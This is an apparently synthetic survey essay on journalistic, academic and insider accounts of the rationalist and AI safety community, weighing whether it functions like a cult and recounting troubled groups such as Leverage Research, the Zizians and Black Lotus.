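# Books and Ethnographies on the Rationalist and AI Safety Community, and Whether It Works Like a Cult

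## The community and the question the accounts ask

The rationalist community is a loose movement, strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members study how to reason better and worry a great deal about advanced artificial intelligence. It grew from two blogs of the late 2000s, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Much of AI safety, the research and advocacy to prevent harm from AI (in this report, mainly catastrophic harm), came from the same community. Since about 2019, journalists, academics, opponents and members have written about the community at length, and they disagree about whether it works like a cult.

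### From a mailing list to a campus

The community's fear of AI came before its interest in self-help, and its oldest organisation is older than its blogs. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the founding to July of that year, a few months after the first messages on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and transhumanism (the aim of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death). Yudkowsky thought that many people on the list reasoned badly. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. He went back to research on AI but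 made less progress than he wanted. He then settled on a longer plan, which was to teach people to think well enough to do AI safety research until a culture existed that could go on without him.

The teaching took place on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, which readers call the Sequences, became the movement's founding text, and in February 2009 he used them as the starting material for a new community site, LessWrong. A year later he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel of about 660,000 words whose hero approaches magic as a scientist would. The novel reached teenagers and brought in some money. When MIRI asked its larger donors of 2013 how they had first heard of the institute, four named the novel.

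Members then began to meet in person. They ran a "minicamp" on rationality in the summer of 2011 and that July filed the papers for a nonprofit, which became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. Some members also moved in together. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 investigation by Brennan, a member of the community, names Benton House as the first rationalist group house and describes its purpose as recruiting talented young rationalists. The website suffered from this activity elsewhere. Around 2013 many of its best writers left for their own blogs or for work in the Bay Area, and by 2016 some people had declared the site dead, according to LessWrong's current team. Oliver Habryka led a relaunch in 2017. His team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective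 altruists.

Lightcone now runs Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that serves as the community's unofficial headquarters. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) reports that the property sold for $16.5 million in about 2022. A legal complaint names Jaan Tallinn, a creator of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as sources of the money. Bankman-Fried's share covered the deposit and was later returned under a court settlement. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* describes seven buildings with bedrooms, offices and session rooms, at roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for a conference or retreat. Projects that Lightcone considers good for the world pay less, or nothing. LessWrong's *Lighthaven* lists regular events including LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers, and MATS,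 a training programme for AI safety researchers. People also meet there on Tuesday evenings to read the Sequences.

### Overlap with effective altruism and AI safety

The community has no membership list. In 2016 Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex became its main meeting point after LessWrong declined, defined the rationalists as people who met through reading LessWrong and who now befriend, employ and date one another. LessWrong still quotes this definition. He compared them to a tribe that starts with a few existing differences, finds a flag to rally round and then develops a culture. By that definition, a person can absorb many of the ideas and remain outside the community. In *Rat Traps*, a critical essay on rationalist writing, Han describes reading the Sequences and following the blogs from 2015 without ever going to a meetup.

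Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement that shares many members with the rationalist community. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Scribner (2026) recounts in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that EA took off in the 2010s through universities and philanthropy, with malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare among its main causes. AI became a major concern for only part of the movement, particularly adherents of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists give great weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and the rationalists were already working on that subject when they took it up.

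The rationalist and EA movements shared houses and funders from early on. The first international EA summit, in 2013, met in an Oakland group house that was also the headquarters of Leverage Research, an organisation with deep ties to the rationalists. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large EA-linked funder, granted CFAR just over a million dollars and MIRI half a million. It funded MIRI despite what it called "strong reservations" about the institute's technical research, which shows that the two organisations did not always agree.

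AI safety has spread further than either the rationalist or the effective altruism (EA) movement. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spent a summer at Lighthaven in the MATS programme, told The New York Times that scientists who are not rationalists also find the work compelling. Many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had EA ties, but neither of the siblings who lead the company, Dario and Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Political opponents tend to ignore such distinctions. In September 2026 Emil Michael, an under secretary at the US Defense Department, traced EA and the push for AI safety to a single "deep-rooted ideology". The distinctions matter when weighing the accounts, because what happened in one Berkeley house is weak evidence about a malaria charity or an engineer who joined a safety team last year.

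### What "cult" can mean

The word "cult" is often just an insult. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that people who fear AI belong to "apocalypse cults" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, applied the word to a company on its way to a trillion-dollar stock market listing, and SE Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, applied it to the core of the AI safety field. Scholars of religion have objected to this use for decades. Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple's *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* treats "cult" as a name for "those religions of which we disapprove". The Conversation's *What is a cult?* adds that strict discipline and obedience cannot define a cult, because the Marine Corps would then count as one. Alexander attributes the word's popularity to people having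 no term left for anything between isolated individuals and an outright cult.

Sociologists used to give "cult" a technical meaning. *Definitions of Cult* (Richardson, 1993) traces the term from the German scholar Ernst Troeltsch to the point where popular, hostile usage took over. In the technical sense, a cult is a small, new religious group outside the established churches, often with a charismatic leader, whose authority comes from followers' belief that the leader has exceptional gifts. This definition does not imply that the group harms anyone. Many scholars now prefer the term "new religious movement".

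The rationalists partly fit this description. They have a founder and a founding text, and hundreds gather each December for a winter solstice celebration with songs and a speech about the fate of the world. Ilia Delio, a professor of theology at Villanova University, told The New York Times that religion is "text and story and ritual" and that all of it applies at Lighthaven. But most rationalists do not think of themselves as religious, and Yudkowsky does not act like a typical prophet. By Brennan's account, he has stayed out of community-building since Benton House and spends time with people who disagree with him.

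Parents who fear that a son or daughter has joined a cult use the word in another sense, to mean a group that controls its members' lives. The practical signs include who decides how long members sleep and whom they see, where their money goes, and what they lose by leaving. Popular writers often attribute such control to brainwashing, but there is little research to support this. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, or "Moonies", whose members isolated recruits and showered them with attention, and found that very few people joined as a result. A group can still seriously harm the few who stay.

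Writers easily mix these meanings, even within a single article. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, quoted Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, who thought the rationalists very nearly a cult because of the billions at stake and the lives transformed by an "eccentric vision." The same article cited Anna Salamon of CFAR, who has said that the leader of the Zizians manipulated vulnerable followers, including by depriving them of food and sleep. The Zizians are a splinter group (a small group that formed in or near the community with its own leader, doctrine or rules) linked to several killings. Epstein was talking about a whole movement's ideas and its influence on everyone else, so he could be right even if no leader had ever deprived a rationalist of food or sleep.

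### Belief, belonging and control

It is more useful to set aside the word "cult" for a while and ask these questions of each account. What do members believe, and how far do they act on it? What holds them together, whether friendship, rent, jobs or ritual? What power does the group have over them, especially over anyone who disagrees or wants to leave?

The answers can differ sharply for the same group. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he came to the rationalists and joined Benton House. He told Brennan that on tired mornings he reminded himself that the "lightcone", rationalist jargon for the entire future of the observable universe, depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. This was an extremely demanding belief, and he lived among people who shared it. Yet Brennan's interviewees remembered everyday life in such houses as learning to drive, finding a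 first programming job and playing quiz games. Blume now works as a programmer and gives to charity. He is one contented former resident, and others may have fared worse, but in his case strong belief and close belonging came with very little control.

Leverage Research differed on that point. Its researchers also lived together and thought their work hugely important, but they came to depend on the organisation for work, meals, housing, therapy, friends and romance, and some found themselves helpless in the wider world after they left. No single leader had to order any of this, which is a reason to ask about control directly and not only look for a guru.

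### Journalists, ethnographers and insiders

How authors gather their material affects which of these questions they can answer. A reporter may spend years on a book but usually has only hours or days with any one person in it. People who agree to talk are normally named unless they negotiate something else first, and the reporter owes them accuracy but doesn't promise that they will like the result. Reporters can also write about people who turn them away. When Habryka declined to let The New York Times tour Lighthaven, the newspaper could still use property records, a legal complaint and the memories of people who had stayed there. Editors check the work, and at some magazines so do professional fact-checkers, though book publishers mostly leave fact-checking to the author. Reporters aim to tell the public something true and to keep it reading. The effort they put in varies greatly. For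 *Public hands*, a hostile sketch of Lighthaven, Thornton (2026) spent one Monday there because other plans had fallen through, with a friend who jokingly called the outing "anthropology".

Anthropologists take much longer. In ethnography, a researcher spends long periods among a group and describes its life from close up. The main method is participant observation, which means joining in the group's activities while studying them. A university ethics board normally reviews the plan. The researcher explains the study to the people in it, asks for their consent and usually changes their names. Changing names makes it safer for people to speak candidly, but it also makes the account harder for others to check. Peer reviewers can test the argument but seldom see the field notes. Ethnographers mostly want to explain how a way of life makes sense to those who live it, and they usually discuss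 their positionality, their own place in relation to the people they describe.

An insider has already spent time in the community before the inquiry starts. Brennan spoke to ten people who had been associated with various groups on the community's edge, and to others who knew its early years. The interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. No ethics board oversaw the work. Brennan decided whom to name, left many speakers anonymous, and withheld the names of some groups that seemed to have harmed nobody. Brennan defends this approach on the grounds that members of a community wary of outsiders talked with unusual honesty. However, an outsider cannot re-interview an unnamed friend of the author, and an author who will keep meeting these people has reasons to be kind. The article also has a practical purpose, and ends with advice on how to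 avoid joining a bad group and how to help someone who is in one.

Most of the longer accounts are journalism. Mark O'Connell wrote about transhumanists in *To Be a Machine* (2017), Tom Chivers about the rationalists in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), and Tom Ough about people who work to prevent global disasters in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* (2023) and Zeke Faux's *Number Go Up* (2023) are about Bankman-Fried. Evan Ratliff reported on the Zizians for *Wired* in 2025, and Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, published *More Everything Forever* the same year.

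The academic works are shorter. Mollie Gleiberman, an anthropologist, wrote *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of "Doing Good"* (2023). In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the shared habits that field uses to decide what counts as knowledge and who counts as an expert. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is their acronym for a set of ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they treat as one.

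| Author | Year | Kind of work | Relation to the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connell | 2017 | Journalist's book | Outsider |
| Chivers | 2019 | Journalist's book | Sympathetic outsider |
| Lewis | 2023 | Journalist's book | Outsider with close access to Bankman-Fried |
| Faux | 2023 | Journalist's book | Outsider, investigative reporter |
| Gleiberman | 2023 | Academic paper | Outside researcher |
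| Ahmed and colleagues | 2024 | Academic article | Outside researchers |
| Gebru and Torres | 2024 | Academic article | Opponents; Torres is a former longtermist |
| Han | 2024 | Magazine essay | Former regular reader, never a member |
| Ough | 2025 | Journalist's book | Sympathetic outsider |
| Becker | 2025 | Journalist's book | Outsider and opponent |
| Ratliff | 2025 | Magazine investigation | Outsider |
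| Brennan | 2025 | Insider's investigation | Member |

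## Sympathetic outsiders: Tom Chivers and Tom Ough

Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* came out in Britain in June 2019. That October the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, called it the first book-length examination of the modern rationalist community. The title comes from Yudkowsky's line that an AI would neither hate nor love you but could use your atoms for something else. A later edition was retitled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. Chivers mainly wanted to know whether the rationalists are right about AI. He also asked whether they are a cult, and concluded that they are not.

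### How Chivers worked

Chivers, a science writer with a philosophy degree, came to the community through its ideas. He reviewed *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for The Telegraph, and he understood Bostrom's central worry, that a powerful machine might do exactly what people told it to do and not what they wanted. Paul Crowley, a rationalist at Google, emailed to congratulate him on understanding this and suggested further reading. Chivers moved on to Slate Star Codex and, by about 2015, the Sequences, the movement's founding text. In a 2022 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Are you a wamb or a nerd?*, he says he was at "peak obsession" with these blogs in 2016. That year he wrote an article about AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and his literary agent suggested a book on the rationalists. Few reporters prepare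 as well as Chivers, who had read the Sequences for pleasure before he had a book to write, but this also means that he liked the material before he had met the people.

Chivers then flew to California to ask people for interviews, and went to meetups in Berkeley and London. He also announced the project under his own name on the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit, where one member warned that it would be a hatchet job. Scott Alexander, who had spoken to Chivers, offered to bet the member $1,000, payable to charity, that it would not be. The member conceded a couple of years later. Yudkowsky refused an interview and answered only technical questions, by Skype according to Aaronson and by email according to Chivers.

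Chivers needed time to get used to the people who did talk to him. Nobody at the meetups made small talk, and his jokes fell flat. The London group spent about two-thirds of a ninety-minute meeting agreeing on rules for who could speak. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, pointed out that two of his reasons for writing the book contradicted each other. Buck Shlegeris, another rationalist, said he would have high confidence in the book if he could jump into Chivers's body and write it himself. The community's "streak of paranoia" about outsiders surprised Chivers most, though he came to think it reasonable.

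### The case for starting with the ideas

Chivers explains much of this behaviour with a distinction he borrowed from the blogger John Nerst. Nerds, in Nerst's sense, care more about being correct than about social harmony. Nerst calls people at the other end of the scale "wambs", a word he made up. Nerds are also good at "decoupling", which means considering a claim apart from its history and associations. Chivers's example is Richard Dawkins, who said that eugenics was morally wrong but that it would work. A decoupler hears two separate claims, while many other people hear a defence of eugenics and think of its history. Chivers doesn't think these people are being stupid, since knowing what a remark will mean to others is a useful skill, but he thinks reporters and rationalists often misunderstand each other in this way.

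He applies the same idea to AI. Most people will accept that computers follow instructions literally, that AI is getting more powerful and that it may one day run important things. They then drop the subject because the conclusion sounds like *The Terminator*, while the rationalists keep following the argument. Chivers argues that a society needs some people who do this, even though they will often be wrong, because otherwise it will miss some large problems. If he is right, a visitor who notes only that rationalists are cold, odd and frightened of robots has learned very little, and also has to ask whether the fear is justified.

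Aaronson most admired Chivers's book for judging the rationalists' ideas "from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive", which he thought almost no other outsider's account had done. Chivers made sure he understood an argument and could repeat it correctly before he attacked it. According to Aaronson, he also kept challenging the rationalists he met, often with objections that would have refuted their worldview if correct, and they enjoyed it.

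That is real evidence against the community being the sort of cult that treats doubt as betrayal. But Chivers was a guest, and he was arguing about AI. Someone who lives in a group house and wants to tell the others that the person in charge is mistreating people has much more to lose. A community might welcome arguments like Chivers's and still punish a resident for making that accusation.

### Is it a cult?

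Chivers takes up the cult question in Part Seven of the book, "The Dark Sides". According to a LessWrong team member in the site's *Discussion thread* on the book, he discusses it sensibly and decides "no". In another chapter of the same part, he argues that "you can't psychoanalyze your way to the truth", so even a correct account of why rationalists fear AI would not show that the fear is mistaken. He also interviewed people hostile to the community, including, according to a reader's review on Goodreads, Sabisky, who called it a sex cult, and Gerard, who called it a money-making one. These are separate accusations, and the evidence for them differs.

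**The leader.** In his newspaper review *Saving the world from AI?*, Ajit Balakrishnan took the book to be about a group "led by" the "strange, irascible and brilliant" Yudkowsky. When Chivers corresponded with Yudkowsky about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, Yudkowsky replied that most people aren't smart enough to apply it case by case and should follow rules. Chivers felt that the remark included him. Aaronson answers the cult accusation by pointing to Alexander, whose constant doubts and self-mockery make him "perhaps the least culty cult leader in human history". This is a good reply to the claim that the whole community obeys one infallible prophet, but it doesn't address the leaders of small groups inside the community.

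Gerard's phrase suggests that someone is getting rich from the followers. The kind of dependence found at Leverage Research can arise without that. Chivers touched on such dependence in the podcast when he tried to say who counts as a rationalist and explained why it is hard to generalise about them. He described circles within circles, from people who had read Slate Star Codex a few times to a centre of Berkeley group houses whose residents live "entirely economically inside" the community.

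Polyamory, having several partners with everyone's knowledge, is much more common among rationalists than elsewhere, though Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast, said that only a minority practise it. Chivers felt obliged to include it as a real feature of the community, and remarks in the book that many people would find it hard not to be jealous. Peter McCluskey replied in *Book review* (2019) that his own jealousy "melted away" once the people around him took up polyamory or something like it. These accounts don't establish whether anyone felt unable to refuse, which would be evidence of control.

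**The doomsday belief.** On this point the community closely resembles a religious movement. Crowley told Chivers that he did not expect Chivers's children to die of old age, meaning that a superhuman AI would either kill them or make them immortal. Steven Poole (2019), in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, asked whether the rationalists were just another millenarian movement, one that expects the end or transformation of the world. He replied that even if they were, people might need to take them seriously, as they should the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth. Chivers reasons similarly. He admits that the community grew partly out of transhumanism and that many of its members are "a strange bunch", but points out that some leading AI researchers share the worry. He names two founders of DeepMind and the researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook.

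So the book's "no" rests mostly on the nature of the beliefs and on how members argue about them. That is enough to answer someone who thinks a strange belief makes a cult, but it doesn't settle how people in the inner circle treat one another.

### The internal double crux

Late in the book, Chivers tries internal double crux, one of the community's methods, on himself. CFAR teaches the method, which grew out of a technique for two people who disagree. Each looks for a crux, a single point that would change their mind. Suppose you favour school uniforms and I don't. If you favour them only because you think they reduce bullying, we can stop arguing about uniforms in general and find out whether that's true. In the internal version, one person holds both sides of the disagreement.

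Chivers was torn about the risk from AI. In The Irish Times' *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, he cited surveys of AI researchers that gave an average chance of about 15 to 20 per cent that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe". Even if that estimate was ten times too high, the chance would still be 1 or 2 per cent within his children's lifetime. He put their chance of dying in a road accident at about 0.5 per cent, and he worried about that a great deal. Yet part of him thought the whole thing sounded like science fiction.

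Anna Salamon of CFAR took Chivers through the exercise. According to press comments reproduced by Bookends, he told her, "I'm scared for my children." He warned readers that it would all sound "a bit mystical and self-helpy" but insisted that it wasn't.

The technique supplies no new evidence about AI, so it gave him no more reason to believe in the danger, but it seems to have connected the number to a feeling. He did not become a convert, and his overall judgement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), is that AI will not definitely destroy humanity but that the possibility isn't remote enough to ignore. He also sees a "small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day credit Yudkowsky, Bostrom and LessWrong with having saved the world.

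A suspicious reader could say that a senior member of the group led a visiting journalist through an emotional exercise in which he ended up voicing the group's central fear. The exercise only slightly resembles what Brennan's later investigation found in some research groups, where trainers broke people down in "debugging" sessions that lasted six hours. Chivers chose to take part, went home afterwards and could publish whatever he liked. Still, a rationalist technique can work on a person's emotions as well as on his arguments, and the result depends a good deal on who runs the session and whether the other person can leave.

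### What the reviewers made of it

Aaronson predicted that critics would call Chivers a closet rationalist who understood the community too well, and agreed with it too much, to write about it with detachment. Praise from the book's admirers partly supports this charge. The member of the LessWrong team said, as a compliment, that the short chapters on feminism and on neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement some of whose writers had appeared on rationalist blogs, gave "the sort of defense that Scott Alexander would give". McCluskey, mostly an insider since 2012, wished that Chivers and Yudkowsky would write a book together, and called this one a close substitute. David Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, found it fair-minded and occasionally critical, and recommended it for its answers to those who belittle the community. Wood shares the community's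 worry about AI and quotes Yudkowsky in his own talks.

Aaronson isn't a neutral judge either, because he is in the book. In 2014 he wrote in a comment on his blog that as a young man he had been terrified of women thinking him a creep, to the point of begging a psychiatrist for drugs to suppress his desires. Some feminist bloggers attacked him for it. Alexander wrote a furious 10,000-word defence, and Chivers calls the comment "thoughtful and rather sweet". Aaronson had known Yudkowsky since about 2006 but had kept his distance, repelled by what he saw as the community's "cultier aspects". The affair was the first reason he gave for moving closer, since it had shown him who his friends were. The others were progress in machine learning, Alexander's writing and some interesting research papers. A reader replied under the review that bad treatment by outsiders is a good reason to join a social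 club but a poor one to join an intellectual movement. I would call that a fair point about belonging, were it not

 for the research and the progress in machine learning, which do bear on whether the ideas are true. Even so, attacks from outside evidently helped to push one sceptical acquaintance towards the group.

McCluskey's complaints are more exacting. Chivers spends seven chapters on biases and ends by warning that knowing about them can make you more biased, but he never connects this problem to CFAR's exercises, which many insiders see as an attempt to solve it. McCluskey estimates that the internal double crux is "maybe 3%" of what CFAR teaches. Chivers only hints vaguely at why other AIs could not stop one bad AI. He calls the rationalists "thoroughgoing utilitarians", though most of the leading ones judge acts by their consequences but avoid committing to so specific a theory.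 He also reports a proposal for treaties on outside scrutiny of AI designs without mentioning that most rationalists doubt such treaties would work.

These complaints are all about ideas. Another complaint in the LessWrong thread is that the book is out of date, since much of it concerns events in 2017 and it misses the relaunch of the website. Insiders were checking whether Chivers had described their beliefs correctly, and he mostly had. Some of them gave the book to their relatives to explain how they spent their lives. Their approval is much better evidence that he understood their beliefs than that he found whatever they would have preferred to keep quiet. He talked mainly to notable figures, whereas Brennan found that most members of the dysfunctional groups were in precarious positions, often mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for a place to sleep. A visiting author is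 unlikely to meet many of them.

Chivers has grown closer to the community since. In the 2022 interview he called himself a "sympathetic outsider" who translates its good ideas for everyone else, and said he had felt protective of the rationalists during Alexander's dispute with The New York Times. He had made friends among rationalists and effective altruists, and had become less confident in his own beliefs. He also liked the idea that the community rewards people for admitting mistakes, which would make it harder for false beliefs to survive as signs of membership. He said he hoped this was true, and wondered whether his hope was itself a belief of that kind.

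### Tom Ough and the Future of Humanity Institute

In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Tom Ough (2025) writes with similar affection about a formal institution. His chapter on Nick Bostrom follows the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom ran at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in April 2024. FHI studied the largest dangers to humanity, and Ough credits its staff with helping to start Overcoming Bias.

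Ough first visited as a newspaper reporter in about 2015 and later interviewed Bostrom and many of his former staff, including Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers hired, and Tanya Singh, who held senior operations jobs. He also spoke to Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic. The head of the philosophy faculty declined to comment, and the university sent only the statement it had already issued. The chapter therefore describes the closure largely from FHI's side, although Ough quotes a former senior employee who thought that the institute had suffered badly for being uncooperative.

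Chivers has a theory of why his subjects are odd, whereas Ough simply enjoys the oddness of his. In his book, Bostrom duels in the street with a foam sword, drinks a vegetable smoothie that he calls his "elixir" and secretly updates a score for the institute on a whiteboard. Sandberg accidentally kills a mouse that he and his fellow lodgers had been trying to trap humanely, and buries it behind the Ashmolean Museum.

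Ough uses the same tone for facts that a hostile writer would have used differently. Staff so respected Bostrom's concentration that Singh knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. A man with a doctorate from Yale Law School began as an unpaid intern doing office chores, a story Bostrom tells to show how attractive FHI was. By 2022 Singh was working hours that Ough jokingly compares to a machine's. All this could be a sign of unhealthy devotion to a leader, or it could equally be what happens when clever people like their work and the university has frozen hiring, as Oxford did in late 2020.

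Ough's chapter treats power at FHI mainly as a problem of management and doesn't ask whether the institute worked like a cult. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter he later showed Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research before relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and said that after it reached the faculty, it set the institute back by about a year. Cremer went further, saying, in Ough's paraphrase, that Bostrom's "autocratic leadership" had overridden signs of trouble. Ough then gives FHI's usual answer to her separate criticism of its research, but no answer to the accusation about leadership.

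Ough should have asked what happened to people who contradicted Bostrom while they still worked for him. His account of those who left is fairly reassuring. Cotton-Barratt sent his criticisms to colleagues and allies, and still said in 2024 that the world had "lost somewhere special". Cremer criticised Bostrom under her own name. Many former staff went on to jobs in AI companies, think tanks and government. The harshest use of power in the chapter is by the university, which investigated Bostrom in 2023 over a racist email he had sent in 1996, and forbade him to contact his colleagues until it cleared him that August. FHI's researchers had the protection of an employer above their director and good prospects elsewhere, which someone lacks if their housemates, employer and friends all belong to one small group in Berkeley.

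## Insiders who investigated groups that went wrong

Brennan thinks the rationalist community as a whole is "remarkably functional", with the gossip and quarrels of any subculture, but that it has also hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which did no harm. Brennan sought out people whom a visiting author is unlikely to meet, and interviewed ten who had links to groups that included three harmful ones: the Zizians, Leverage Research, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan calls such groups "dysfunctional" to avoid an argument over what counts as a cult.

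### What Brennan thinks went wrong

Brennan starts with the Sequences, which in Brennan's reading implicitly promise that there is an art of thinking better, and that anyone who learns it can become brilliant, happy and one of the few people who shape humanity's future. Some readers reach the community hoping that a trustworthy authority will remake their minds and give them a part in saving the world. They find ordinary people who know some statistics and cognitive behavioural therapy, so anyone who still offers to transform them has a ready audience. The evidence for this part of the argument is thin. Several interviewees thought that the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult, but many more people have read them than have joined such a group, and Mike Blume of Benton House believed the same promises and did well.

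Who joins also matters, because members who are already in trouble have more problems that the group promises to solve and find it harder to leave. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people come out of the same organisation with very different stories, depending largely on whether they felt secure enough to push back or go. One interviewee blamed the early rationalists, who had helped one another when they were struggling but later wanted to be around only people who already had their lives in order. Brennan isn't sure, since the early community failed people too.

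Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, led the Black Lotus camp and exploited both the promise and the need. Its members used shared frameworks, including the roleplaying game *Mage: the Ascension*, to get past social norms and take charge of their lives. Dill supposedly understood the frameworks best, which gave him a lot of control over everyone else. He convinced some people that he was a genius who would do extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so almost any amount of their time and money seemed well spent on curing him. When a follower objected to his behaviour, he would consult several others, and if three thought he was wrong and one thought he was right, he sent his one supporter to talk to the objector. Yet a member who had been stuck in a dead-end job told Brennan that Dill put him in charge of building the camp, and that he found he could run a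 team of a dozen people. Another member remembered the camp as beautiful whenever Dill was away.

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs did the damage, whereas many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary and look for threats, sleeplessness, isolation or a manipulative leader. At Black Lotus, Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and he dissected outsiders' choices to expose a hidden motive. One interviewee considered this teaching the group's worst harm, worse than the sexual violations or the coercion into taking drugs. The Zizians argued for years for an unusual decision theory (a theory of how a rational agent should choose) under which one should always escalate when threatened. Maximilian Snyder, who allegedly murdered a witness against several of them, seems to have had little contact with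 their leader beyond reading her blog.

Snyder is the best example for Brennan's side, because hardly anyone was in a position to coerce him. But Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians is speculative, because they have no former members to interview. Dill's teaching that all outsiders were liars is a more doubtful example. Anyone who believed this had nobody outside the group to ask for help, so the belief was itself a means of control.

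Two rationalist virtues make a bad belief more dangerous. "Taking ideas seriously" means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency" means pursuing your goals even by unusual or rule-breaking methods. Brennan doesn't want to give up either, and credits them with the rationalists' early warnings about COVID-19 and AI. They cause trouble when a person acts boldly on an idea that somebody else worked out. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, told Brennan that rationalists "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

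Fear of AI adds to the pressure, because many rationalists who feel it lack the skills for AI research or policy. Brennan thinks some put up with painful psychological sessions because they hope to cure whatever is stopping them from helping. In the bad groups, these sessions filled the day. One person recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let your comrades down. Brennan concludes that groups tend to stay healthy while they work on something in the outside world and to go wrong when they mostly analyse one another.

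Leverage's research groups can be roughly compared because they shared a founder and a set of techniques. The groups with practical aims, such as the one that developed the cryptocurrency Reserve, were more functional than those that held ten-hour sessions. Steadier people may have chosen the practical projects, which could partly explain the difference. CFAR also worked on people's minds, but it mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that didn't seem to help.

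One interviewee suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Brennan doesn't say whether this is true, and ten interviews about groups that mostly went wrong couldn't settle it. The interviews are better evidence of how such groups go wrong. To guard against that, Brennan recommends having friends who aren't rationalists, keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and distrusting any long chain of reasoning that ends in hurting someone.

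### Leverage Research

The fullest account of Leverage is Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), a report of about 14,000 words published in her own newsletter on 1 July. Geoff Anders, a philosopher with a doctorate from Rutgers, founded Leverage in 2011. He showed Laurenson a chart of his life plan, which begins with a box marked "Answer all philosophical questions" and ends with improving the world as much as possible. He told Jaan Tallinn that the world's worst problems persisted for lack of insight into human behaviour, not for lack of money or technology. Tallinn gave him $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel gave several hundred thousand more. The researchers soon outgrew their group house and moved to a four-storey building in Oakland. The collaboration had almost 45 people at its peak, according to LessWrong's reference page *Leverage Research*.

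According to Connection Theory, Anders's theory of the mind, people have basic goals and act to reach them. If a bad habit rests on a belief about how to reach a goal, changing the belief should end the habit. In "charting", a person drew these beliefs and actions as boxes joined by arrows and looked for the belief at fault, often with a colleague. Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, traced his unease at walking past strangers to beliefs about how society labels people creepy. He talked these through with a colleague until he felt a wave of calm, and was less anxious afterwards. Another researcher charted her beliefs about her cluster headaches in 2016 and told Laurenson in 2024 that she no longer lost days to them.

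Anders made such results more persuasive with a thought experiment. He asked Tyler Alterman, who had worked in psychology laboratories, to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another and floating again. He asked whether Alterman would need a scientific tool before he trusted what he had seen. Alterman and others concluded that they should look for effects too large to need a controlled trial. But people never float without the pill, whereas anxiety and headaches come and go by themselves and can respond to expectation, so researchers need a control group to tell whether a treatment caused the improvement.

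By 2017 Anders had also promised Thiel that within three years Leverage would find or create ten "masters" who excelled at a discipline. A visiting teacher introduced bodywork, a form of therapeutic touch, which quickly impressed funders. Leverage warned recruits that its psychological techniques could cause shaking, severe depression and paranoia. James Dama, who arrived in 2017 with a doctorate in chemical physics, sometimes heard screams through the walls, and people assured him this was normal.

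On 4 July 2018 Emily Crotteau, one of the most skilled bodyworkers, called a meeting about safety. She had listed headaches, fever, nausea and fear, and her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. She wanted to slow the research down. She says Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. He says he believed she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork.

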